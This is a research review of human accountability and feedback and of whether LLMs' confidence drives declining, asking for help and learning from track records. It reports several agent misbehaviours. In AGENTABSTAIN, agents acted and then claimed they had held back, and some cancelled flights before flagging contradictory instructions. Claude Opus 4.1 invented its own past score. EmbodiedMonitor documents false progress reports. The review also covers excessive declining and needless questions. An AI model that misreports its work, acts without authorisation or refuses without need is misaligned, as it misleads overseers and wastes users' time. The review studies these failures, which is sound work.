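People also care about how they look to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed when having to answer for one's judgments reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* reported an experiment testing a model which predicts that people who know their audience's views will move towards them. People who don't know those views and haven't yet committed themselves are predicted to think more flexibly and criticise their own ideas in advance. Those who have already taken a position are predicted to put their effort into defending it.

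Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps, he said, only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. An analyst who states her probability after her director has praised a project may respect her audience but meets none of the other conditions.

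Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested accountability over ten months in the fourth year of the geopolitical tournament. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts, the quality of their reasoning, or both. The researchers then averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on a version of the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2. The accuracy group scored 0.28, the reasoning group 0.33, and the group that answered for both 0.30. A separate comparison group that answered for neither scored 0.41.

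However, the groups also received different feedback. People held accountable for accuracy received their Brier score whenever a question closed. People held accountable for reasoning learned the outcomes but did not get their scores until the season ended. The comparison group received no feedback during the tournament, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that it was not well matched with the others. Some or all of the benefit could therefore have come from seeing the scores.

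### Incentives without feedback, and feedback without incentives

Camerer and Hogarth offer the plausible conjecture that feedback and incentives strengthen each other, because money can do little to improve people's decisions if they don't know how good their earlier ones were.

Feedback can make people's confidence more realistic even when they aren't paid for it, as in Niu and Harvey's first experiment, where the only bonus was for close forecasts. There is less evidence that payment works without feedback. Bröder and colleagues' subjects made all their predictions before the memory test, so they couldn't learn from their results, and payment made their calibration worse. But the payment rule was flawed, so the study is a poor test of whether payment works without feedback.

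There is also little evidence about serious penalties. Lebreton and colleagues never put more than €2 at stake on a single answer, and Camerer and Hogarth note that university ethics committees object to experiments in which people lose money.

A good test would give some people feedback, some payment under a proper rule, some both and some neither. None of the experiments above did this. In the closest one that Camerer and Hogarth describe, Wright and Aboul-Ezz asked students to estimate how the test scores, ages and starting salaries of recent business graduates were distributed. Students who were paid under a proper rule had an average error of 0.04 in their probabilities, compared with 0.07 for unpaid students. But the experimenters explained the scoring rule only to the paid students, who may have done better because they understood how it penalizes confident mistakes, rather than because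 they were paid.

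## Does a language model's confidence decide whether it answers, declines or asks for help?

A track record that lowers a model's confidence will make it more cautious only if that confidence affects what it does. In experiments, models do decline and ask for help more often when they are less confident. But confidence only loosely predicts what they do, and agents often carry on with tasks they should have stopped.

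### How confident models are to begin with

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident in their answers on average, but 79% of the answers were right. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and underconfident on easier science and reading questions, a pattern also found in people and known as the hard–easy effect.

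One set of questions varied only in difficulty. The model was told a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the person's age at death, and stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the true chance from official life tables. When the guess had to be within a year, the models estimated a 34% chance on average, but the true chance was about 10%.

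Some models hardly adjusted their confidence to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, was 80% confident on average when the true chance was 53%. Its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for each extra point of difficulty, as it would if a model stated the same confidence for every question. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did much better: their overconfidence rose by only 0.17 points for each point of difficulty, and their average confidence (53.5%) was close to the true chance (54.2%).

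The difficulty of these questions, however, is easy to see, because a guess within one year is harder than a guess within 20. Judging whether a software patch will work is less straightforward. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro greatly overestimated how likely its patches were to work, even though it is a newer reasoning model.

Much of this overconfidence comes from post-training, in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after post-training on multiple-choice exam questions. The average calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.19 after post-training, and to 0.22 when the researchers also used the chat format, which divides the text into user and assistant messages.

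Models were also more confident in an answer that appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and one of its four answer options, placed in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The models' confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's message, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence.

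Moving the answer to the user's message therefore improved calibration. But the researchers tried all four options as the answer, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have done the same. The improvement doesn't mean that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Does low confidence make a model decline?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-phase test of this question. In the first phase, GPT-4o and three other models answered 1,000 factual questions by choosing one of four options. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. They used 1,000 other questions to adjust these probabilities to match how often the model was right. They also showed each model its own answer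 and asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be right, using one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. The instructions advised the models to be careful because some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Right with option to decline | Wrong with option to decline | Declined |
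|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 14% | 4% | 82% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 40% | 16% | 44% |

A model's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would decline to answer in the second. For GPT-4o, 10 points more confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points. GPT-4o's confidence predicted declining far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the amount of relevant text on Wikipedia did, which suggests that the model wasn't just declining questions that looked hard or concerned obscure topics.

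Kumaran and colleagues also estimated each model's natural threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or decline. This was 38% for Gemma and 74% for DeepSeek. They report 77% for GPT-4o, but their simplest statistical model, which uses only confidence, gives 56%.

These thresholds are gradual. On the fitted curves, when confidence falls from 60% to 50%, the chance of declining rises from 23% to 34% for Gemma and from 68% to 79% for DeepSeek. So if a track record lowered confidence from 60% to 50%, we should expect it to change only about one decision in nine.

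The models were not very good at choosing which questions to decline. For every 100 questions, declining lost GPT-4o about 34 right answers and avoided 23 wrong ones, while DeepSeek lost 54 and avoided 28. Declining this often would improve GPT-4o's total score only if a wrong answer lost at least 1.5 times as many points as a right answer earned, and DeepSeek's only if it lost at least 1.9 times as many. The false warning about unanswerable questions gave the models some reason to be this cautious.

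### Changing confidence from the inside

Confidence could predict declining without causing it, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity, a technique called activation steering. They recorded this activity on 25 questions where Gemma strongly favoured an answer over declining and 25 where it barely did, and calculated the average difference between the two sets. Then, while Gemma worked on 500 other questions, they added this difference to its activity to raise its confidence or subtracted it to lower it.

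Gemma declined about 28% of the questions without steering, 7% with the strongest steering toward higher confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest steering toward lower confidence. Of the answers it still gave, 59% were right when it declined the most, compared with 54% when it declined the least. Lowering Gemma's confidence thus made it decline many more questions but only slightly improved the accuracy of its remaining answers.

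This is strong evidence that Gemma's internal activity affects whether it declines, but weaker evidence that the activity represents confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, so the difference they added or subtracted may partly work by pushing Gemma directly towards or away from declining. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measured this shift partly by the change in the probability of declining, which is nearly the same as the outcome they wanted to explain.

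### Telling a model when to ask

In the fourth phase, the instructions included a threshold that ranged from 0% to 100%. The models had to silently estimate how likely they were to be right, answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise ask an all-knowing model for help.

A model that was 80% confident and followed these instructions exactly would answer at any threshold below 80% and ask at any threshold above it. GPT-4o asked much too readily. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to ask as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. DeepSeek responded weakly to the threshold. For a given question, raising the threshold by 60 points increased its chance of asking by at most 36 points. Each 10-point rise in the threshold made the answers GPT-4o still gave more accurate by only about 1 point.

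The wording of the instruction also mattered. With the wording used for the other models, Gemma asked for help on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model rewrite the instruction in 20 ways and chose the version that made Gemma ask every time at a threshold of 100%. They also left a fifth model, Llama, out of the analysis because it had declined only 4% of questions in the second phase. Their results therefore describe models and instructions they already knew to produce some caution, and an engineer can't assume her own agent will respond the same way.

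The phrases that models chose to describe their confidence also helped to predict what they did, even after the researchers accounted for the adjusted probabilities. This held for all four models in both the second and fourth phases, although the phrases were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. If a track record changes how a model describes its confidence, its behavior may therefore change too.

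### When actions and confidence come apart

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, with less encouraging results. In one experiment, the models estimated the chances of future events and then bet up to $100 at a prediction market's odds. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 75%, the model should bet against the event because, by its own estimate, the market overrates it.

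The models often bet on the side that was wrong according to their own estimates. Even the most consistent ones chose the right side at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in most of their bets. Six of the seven models had bet on the right side of a fair coin toss, so they could handle the simplest case.

The models may have confused a likely event with a good bet. They saw the market's odds only when they came to bet, and may have changed their minds then, but a model that moved from 60% towards the market's 75% should still bet against the event, or not bet at all if it fully accepted the market's figure.

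In a second experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool only if they were unsure. The tool reliably gave correct answers. The models generally searched more when they were less confident. This relationship was moderate for most models, but for some it almost disappeared under certain measures of confidence. In a third experiment, the researchers told the models that their answers were wrong. The models tended to stick to the answers they were more confident in, and GPT-4o and its smaller version did this most consistently.

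Better-calibrated models were not clearly more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments, but this estimate is rough because it comes from only seven models.

The tasks explain part of the difference between the two studies. A model only has to choose a fifth option to decline a question, but to bet, it has to compare its estimate with a price, pick a side and decide on an amount, and it can make a mistake at each step.

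But the search experiment closely resembles Kumaran and colleagues' fourth phase, and these two experiments differ mainly in their standards. Pal and colleagues measured the models against perfect consistency, while Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence predicted declining better than other features did. Confidence was the better predictor, but it left most of the variation in GPT-4o's decisions unexplained (the pseudo-R² was 0.11, where 1 would mean perfect prediction). Both studies are consistent with a real but loose link between confidence and action.

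### Agents that should have stopped

The instructions in these experiments included the options to decline or look for help. A deployed agent often has to notice on its own that it should stop, sometimes halfway through a task.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments, where agents could use tools such as email, files and bank transfers. In one task of each pair, the agent should do as the user asks. The other task differs in one detail, such as missing information, contradictory instructions or a broken tool, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair.

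On average, the 17 models passed 81% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59% of those they should have stopped. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of the pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Opus was more cautious, passing 79% of the tasks it should have stopped and 76.5% of those it should have carried out, compared with 65% and 90.5% for Gemini.

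In 18% of the attempts at tasks they should have stopped, agents avoided the harmful action but didn't refuse or ask, so the user didn't learn about the problem. In 20%, they went ahead without objecting. In another 3%, they acted and then said they had held back. Seven models, for example, cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

On tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's output and carried on in 74% of the failures. Higher stakes made little difference. On the tasks they should have stopped, agents refused 63% of the time when the task would have changed something, such as by sending money, and 62% of the time when it only called for a report.

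Liu and colleagues did not measure confidence, so we can't tell whether the agents were overconfident or ignored their doubts. Their tasks also test whether an agent notices a fault in the request or its surroundings, while the contracts in Barkan and colleagues' experiment test whether a model can judge its own ability. A record of failed patches gives an agent little reason to look for contradictions in its instructions.

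### Doubts about the request

A single confidence figure doesn't show whether an agent is unsure because the task is hard or because the request is vague. A question will help if a shopper asks for a shirt without mentioning a colour or size, but the shopper may have nothing to add if hundreds of shirts fit a detailed description.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asked agents at each step to rate their confidence in the next action and to rate, from 0 to 1, how incomplete the request seemed. If an agent rated incompleteness at 0.5 or more, it had to ask the user for clarification. Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks after removing important details from half the requests.

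Agents that gave both numbers were better at choosing which requests to ask about than agents that gave only their confidence. On the household tasks, their average F1 score was 73% higher. F1 combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that the agent asked about.

The extra number may have slightly lowered the agents' success rate. Across all the tasks, including standard ones with no details removed, agents succeeded 27.0% of the time with both numbers and 28.6% with confidence alone. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent so much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete that they neglected the task. But the difference in success rates is small and could be due to chance, since each agent attempted only 100 tasks of each kind.

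Models also behaved very differently at the same threshold. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about only 48% of the incomplete requests, but 94% of its questions were necessary. DeepSeek-v3.2 asked about 93% of the incomplete requests, but only 59% of its questions were necessary. When Matsnev raised the threshold to 0.75, DeepSeek asked about 98% of the incomplete requests, and 80% of its questions were necessary. GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking questions and asked about only 4% of the incomplete requests.

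### When to decline, when to ask and what it costs

Declining gives up the task, while asking uses someone's time but may still get it done, so the two need different thresholds.

The experiments often don't clearly separate declining from asking for help. In Kumaran and colleagues' second phase, the fifth option meant declining. In the fourth, it meant consulting an all-knowing model with no stated penalty, so the tested model could reasonably have chosen it more often. Liu and colleagues accept either a refusal or a question as correct, so their scores can't show whether an agent chose the more useful one.

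Needless questions can take up a lot of people's time. DeepSeek's results at the lower threshold imply that it asked questions about roughly 65% of the complete household requests. Half of the requests in that test were incomplete, but the share may be much smaller in real work. Suppose an agent that asks at the same rates receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are incomplete. It would ask 93 necessary questions and about 585 needless ones. At two minutes each, the needless ones would take more than 19 hours to answer. People who receive that many questions may also start to approve whatever the agent suggests without reading it, which would make the necessary questions less useful.

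Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 500,000 real-world sessions, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. We would expect this if the agent asked when it was unsure. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and the data don't show how many of its questions were useful.

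Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to collect test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%) and get approval for an action (11%). Anthropic's list of reasons does not include expecting to fail, which is the reason for stopping that a track record would be most likely to supply.

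Users also change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

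## What happens when a model is shown its own past results?

Models that see their own past results usually become slightly less confident, but they rarely get much better at predicting which tasks they will fail. In the contract experiment, a modest loss of confidence was enough to make Claude Sonnet 3.5 decline about half of the contracts and start earning money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed when given the same contracts.

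### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues took their contracts from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python programming tasks. They used only the 271 tasks that every model solved and the 193 that every model failed. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable contracts, and each model went through all of them. (For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the researchers replaced a few tasks to keep this pattern.)

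Half of the contracts at every position were therefore solvable, and a run of failures did not change the odds that the next one would be. By counting its results, a model could learn only that it succeeded about half the time. To learn which contracts to avoid, it had to compare the tasks it had failed with the ones it had solved, all of which stayed in its context.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about 50% of contracts, the same share a judge would accept if they knew exactly which ones the model could solve. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate and stayed well above 50%. Its profit rose even though its AUROC, a measure of how well its confidence separated contracts it could solve from those it couldn't, did not improve.

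GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but its confidence and acceptance rate barely changed, and its average profit remained close to zero. This suggests that it accepted nearly everything, in which case better sorting could not affect its decisions.

AUROC rose slightly for most of the other models between the first and ninth contracts, but fell for several smaller ones. More capable models tended to learn more from their results, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model's average estimate fell as far as 50%.

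### How a model can earn more without judging better

Let A be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts, and B the share of unsolvable ones. Half of the contracts are solvable, and each accepted contract earns or loses $1, so

expected profit per contract = (A − B)/2.

A model that accepts every contract has A = B = 1 and earns nothing. One that accepts all the solvable contracts and no others earns 50 cents per contract. A model between these extremes earns more by becoming stricter if B falls by more than A.

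Suppose a model faces 100 solvable and 100 unsolvable contracts and states these chances of success:

| Stated confidence | Solvable contracts | Unsolvable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 25 |
| 85% | 30 | 35 |
| 75% | 10 | 40 |

The model's AUROC is 0.72. At first it accepts every contract, because it estimates that each has a chance of success above its 70% threshold. In response to its failures, it lowers every estimate by 10 points and perhaps also raises its threshold to 80%.

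| | Mean confidence | Contracts accepted | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 87% | 100% | $0 |
| Confidence 10 points lower | 77% | 75% | $0.15 |
| Confidence lower and threshold at 80% | 77% | 42.5% | $0.175 |

The model's AUROC stays at 0.72, and it is still overconfident by 27 points at the end. But it now declines the contracts it was least sure of, most of which were unsolvable. Claude Sonnet 3.5 follows the same pattern. It accepts far fewer contracts, its confidence falls by less, its AUROC does not improve, and its profit rises.

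The second step, raising the threshold to 80%, helped much less than the first. It added only 2.5 cents, because 30 of the 65 contracts it ruled out were solvable.

### Are the models averse to risk?

The most profitable threshold was 50%. To find out what thresholds the models used, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had made or lost so far. For each group, they found the level of stated confidence that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions.

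The researchers then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. If p is the threshold, a model with w dollars should be indifferent between declining a contract and accepting one that it rates at exactly p:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u is the value the model places on an amount of money. This means that gaining a dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much as losing one. At a threshold of 50%, gains and losses count equally. At 80%, gaining a dollar is worth only a quarter as much as losing one. All the models came out as risk averse, though most were less so after losing more than $2.

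However, a model can have a high threshold without disliking risk. If a risk-neutral model rates contracts at 80% when it has an even chance of solving them, it should accept only contracts it rates above 80%. A model with a high threshold may therefore have learned to discount its inflated estimates without changing them. The instructions could also have raised the threshold, because they told the model to decline any contract it wasn't confident about.

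The close match between confidence and decisions is also weaker evidence than it looks. The models stated both in a single line, with the confidence first, which encourages decisions that fit the stated confidence. And if a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a confidence threshold of zero, which predicts that it accepts every contract, is already right about 95% of its decisions.

The difference between winning and losing models is also hard to interpret. A model that is $3 down has also been shown at least three failures, so its threshold may reflect that record rather than its response to losing money.

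### The record, the advice and the tasks

The instructions advised the models to learn from past failures, and a message before each new contract reminded them to reflect on their results. The advice alone can't explain why the models became more cautious after the first contract, since they had the same instructions from the start. But it may have contributed once they had results to learn from, so an engineer who adds only the record may see a smaller effect.

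The experiment also had no comparison group of models that worked through nine contracts without learning their results. In Niu and Harvey's inflation experiment, people without feedback grew more confident as they went along. A model's confidence might also drift during a long conversation, so without that group, it is unclear how much of the change came from the results.

The AUROC figures may understate what the models learned. Barkan and colleagues calculated AUROC at each position by comparing estimates from all 512 sequences. By the ninth contract, a model that has failed six times may give lower estimates than it would have given after six successes, even for the same task. Its earlier results are unrelated to whether the ninth contract is solvable, so these differences add noise that pulls AUROC towards 0.5. A model could therefore have become better at distinguishing tasks it can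 solve from tasks it can't within a sequence without its AUROC rising.

The tasks were also unusually clear-cut. Every model could solve half of them and no model could solve the other half, which left out tasks that an agent solves only sometimes and that are probably harder to sort. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks would also have much less to gain from learning to decline.

Because declined contracts brought no feedback, a model that declined half of its first eight contracts had only four results to learn from.

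Finally, Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, the working-out that many models do before they reply. Otherwise, a model could have solved the task before estimating its chance of success. But many agents do reason before they act, and an agent that can think about its earlier failures may use them better than one that has to reply at once. Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with tasks too long for a model to complete in its hidden reasoning.

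### Can models learn from the work itself?

A model might not need its track record if it could judge its chances of success from the task or from how the work was going. Barkan and colleagues tested this in their two other experiments, in which the models never found out whether they had succeeded.

In the first experiment, models estimated their probability of solving each of the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. Every model was overconfident, although they had been told that a failure would be very costly. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones and appeared to be better at making this distinction, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

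In the other experiment, ten models worked on 499 software problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and requests. They could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each call they estimated their chance of success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

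The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting level. The models quickly gained confidence on problems they went on to solve, which helped separate these from the problems they would fail. But they also slowly gained confidence on the problems they would fail, and the difference shrank. Several of the models separated the two groups much better when they reviewed their finished solutions.

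Not all Claude models gain confidence as they work. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, one Claude model's confidence estimates fell sharply during the task, but its AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures, fell too. Neither a rise nor a fall in confidence was a good guide to which tasks would fail.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) may explain the Sonnet models' growing confidence. It tested eight models on tasks that involved finding objects and moving around, and asked them to report their progress and forecast whether they would succeed. While their forecasts stayed the same, the models became more confident after reporting progress, even when they had made none. False reports raised confidence less than true ones. A model that keeps mistaking activity for progress could therefore come to expect success because of its own reports.

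Information from outside the model worked better. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, all eight models generally became less confident after an explicit error message, such as a notice that they could not reach a destination. An error message is outcome feedback about a single step, and the model can understand it without judging its own work.

### Looking back without learning the score

In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can tell that a test went badly before they see their marks, as people often can. They used four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini (originally called Bard), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. In five studies, people and chatbots predicted football results or Oscar winners, identified drawings, or answered questions about trivia and university life. Both before and after each task, they estimated their number of correct answers.

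Before a task, both people and chatbots were usually overconfident about how well they would do. After it, people tended to correct their estimates. In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash gives the typical example of someone who expects 18 right answers, gets 15, and might then guess 16. The chatbots, especially ChatGPT and Gemini, often failed to make this correction, and some became more overconfident. On average, Gemini expected to identify 10.03 of 20 drawings, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

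The researchers asked for the second estimate without giving the chatbots any feedback, as Oppenheimer explains in the Psychonomic Society's podcast interview *The overconfidence of LLMs*, so this result isn't evidence that models ignore their track records. People could still remember which questions had felt hard, and he thinks the chatbots lacked this feeling of difficulty. The study therefore shows that the chatbots were poor at marking their own work. They might have adjusted their estimates if they had been told that Gemini scored 1 out of 20.

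A model that can't tell whether its own answers are right has more to gain from learning its results. In the trivia experiment by Arkes and colleagues, feedback changed people's confidence most when it surprised them, and Gemini's score would have been very surprising.

It is still unclear whether models benefit from feedback as much as people do. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, lists improvement through feedback and training among the possible differences between people and models.

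### A record of fifty quiz answers

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, tested a record that came from a separate quiz. They first posted the study in August 2025 and later revised it. Each model answered 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. It stated a confidence c between 25% and 99% in each answer and scored

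30 × log₂(4c) if it was right, and

30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3) if it was wrong.

With four options, a random guess has a 25% chance of being right, and a model that reports 25% scores zero whether it is right or wrong. At 90% confidence, it gains 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. At 99%, it gains 60 or loses 187. The scoring is a version of the logarithmic rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true confidence.

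Fang and colleagues then placed the model's record before every new question. The record listed the answer, confidence, correct answer and score for each of the 50 rounds. It also included the model's accuracy and average confidence so far, and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." They instructed the model to adjust if its confidence had been too high or too low.

The record combined outcome feedback with calibration feedback, but it gave the answers only as letters and left out the questions. A model could learn from this record that it was overconfident, but not which subjects it should be less sure about.

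The researchers tested four models on exam-style questions, trivia and school maths. They ran each model with and without the record, and with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step", to separate the effect of the record from the effect of reasoning. The table shows the averages.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
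| Record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

Fang and colleagues report that their method, which combines step-by-step reasoning with a record of the model's past results, reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 58%. Most of the reduction came from the reasoning. Reasoning alone reduced ECE by 0.145, while the record alone reduced it by 0.032, about a tenth of the original error. Adding the record to models that were already reasoning step by step reduced ECE by 0.036, about a fifth of the remaining error.

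Reasoning also improved calibration partly by raising accuracy rather than lowering confidence. Google's Gemma 3 27B got 30% of the maths questions right without step-by-step reasoning and 95% with it, and its ECE fell from 0.689 to 0.035. These figures suggest that it was about 99% confident both times.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B remained very overconfident on maths questions after reading a record of its mistakes on questions about misconceptions. Without step-by-step reasoning, it got only about 12% of the maths questions right. Reading the record reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) on these questions from 0.833 to 0.770, so its confidence was still about 77 percentage points too high.

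### Did the record improve sorting?

The record raised AUROC only for the models that had sorted their answers little better than chance without it. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.61 for Llama and from 0.56 to 0.65 for Gemma. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 0.72 to 0.68 for o3-mini and from 0.72 to 0.69 for gpt-oss-20B.

If a model gives 99% confidence for nearly every answer, its ratings can't show any differences in how uncertain it is about each one. A record that leads it to use lower numbers may reveal those differences, even though the record contains nothing about the new questions. This would explain why Llama and Gemma improved, but the experiment did not test it. When the models reasoned step by step, adding the record raised AUROC slightly for Gemma and lowered it for the other three.

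The record could also worsen calibration that was already good. On the maths questions, gpt-oss-20B had an ECE of only 0.011 without the record or the reasoning instruction. With the record alone, its ECE rose to 0.049, although its accuracy hardly changed.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that feedback lowered models' confidence without making it a better guide to which answers were right. The models judged whether they had perceived or only imagined items from earlier in a conversation. With corrective feedback, their odds of giving a higher confidence rating fell by 14%. Without feedback, they were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and with feedback the pattern reversed. Both differences were only 0.06 points on the confidence scale, but they were too consistent to attribute to chance.

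### How long a record, and how should it keep score?

Fang and colleagues also varied the length of the quiz for Llama and Gemma. The next table gives the average ECE on exam-style and maths questions, with step-by-step reasoning throughout.

| Rounds in the record | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

A record of ten rounds worked about as well as one of fifty, but a record of 100 appeared to work less well. Fang and colleagues suggest that a long record crowds the context and makes it harder to pick out what it shows. However, results varied considerably from run to run, so the apparent decline may be due to chance.

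People also seem to need only a few results before they lower their confidence. If a model mainly learns from its record that it is overconfident, ten rounds may be enough, and forty more will only repeat the lesson. Learning which kinds of question to doubt would probably take many more results, but this record left out the questions.

In another test, Fang and colleagues replaced the logarithmic rule with a linear one, in which a right answer earned c − 0.25 and a wrong answer lost the same amount. They describe this rule as strictly proper, but it has the same flaw as Bröder and colleagues' payments for predicting recall: a model that is more than 50% likely to be right maximizes its expected score by reporting the highest allowed confidence, 99%.

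Yet the flawed rule did almost as well, with an average ECE about 0.01 higher. The models had apparently not learned to maximize their scores. The method does not seem to depend on the scores, perhaps because both records also included the model's accuracy, its average confidence and a statement that it was overconfident.

The verdict "You are overconfident" might have been enough to lower the ECE on its own. Fang and colleagues did not test it alone, nor did they test telling the model to adjust its confidence without showing it a record. They also did not let the models decline questions, so we can't tell whether the lower ECE would have led to better decisions.

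Adding examples to the prompt is not a reliable alternative. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) added three examples before asking three models for their confidence. All three models' Brier scores got slightly worse on trivia and slightly better on school maths.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* also suggests that models have information about their chances of success that they don't express. On trivia questions, the stated confidence of Olmo 3 7B had a Brier score of 0.27, where lower is better, which is about the same as random numbers. A probe, a small program trained to predict success from the model's internal activity, scored 0.11. A track record might help most if it taught a model to use the information it already has, but none of the records described here clearly did this.

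### Does it matter whose record it is?

If a model becomes more cautious after reading its record, it may be applying the results to itself or just reacting to a list of failures. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some models their own record and others a false record or another model's. None of the experiments above did this, but several related ones show how models respond to other agents' records and to false expressions of doubt.

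In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had models play a game in which they could answer a question themselves or pass it to a teammate. Before the game, each model saw 50 earlier questions with its own answers and was told which ones the teammate had got right, but not which ones it had got right itself. Nearly all the models passed more questions to the teammate when the teammate had a better record, so they could use a record to judge another agent. But some rarely passed questions even when the teammate had got all 50 right.

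When it had no results of its own to go on, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made them up. In one explanation, it claimed to have got 22% of the earlier questions right, and it passed the current question to its teammate. In others, it claimed 64% and answered the question itself. Its estimates of the teammate's score were much more accurate, at 36% to 38% when the true figure was 40%. Ackerman suggests that the model may have adjusted its invented score to fit its decision. Showing the model its real score would have made this harder.

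The model would have used its teammate best by handing it only the questions the model was likely to get wrong. A team that did this could have beaten both of its members working alone. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team beat both, on two of the four sets of questions, by 5 and 9 percentage points.

Newer models make few mistakes in using a partner's record when the problem has a clear solution. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested them on choices between delegating to an imperfect partner and using a backup that takes more points. In one problem, the partner has just failed at job Y, and the model must decide whether to give it job X. Success at the two jobs is unrelated, and the partner still has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at X. Delegating loses 3.18 points on average and the backup loses 3.5, so the model should delegate despite the failure.

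| Model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91% |
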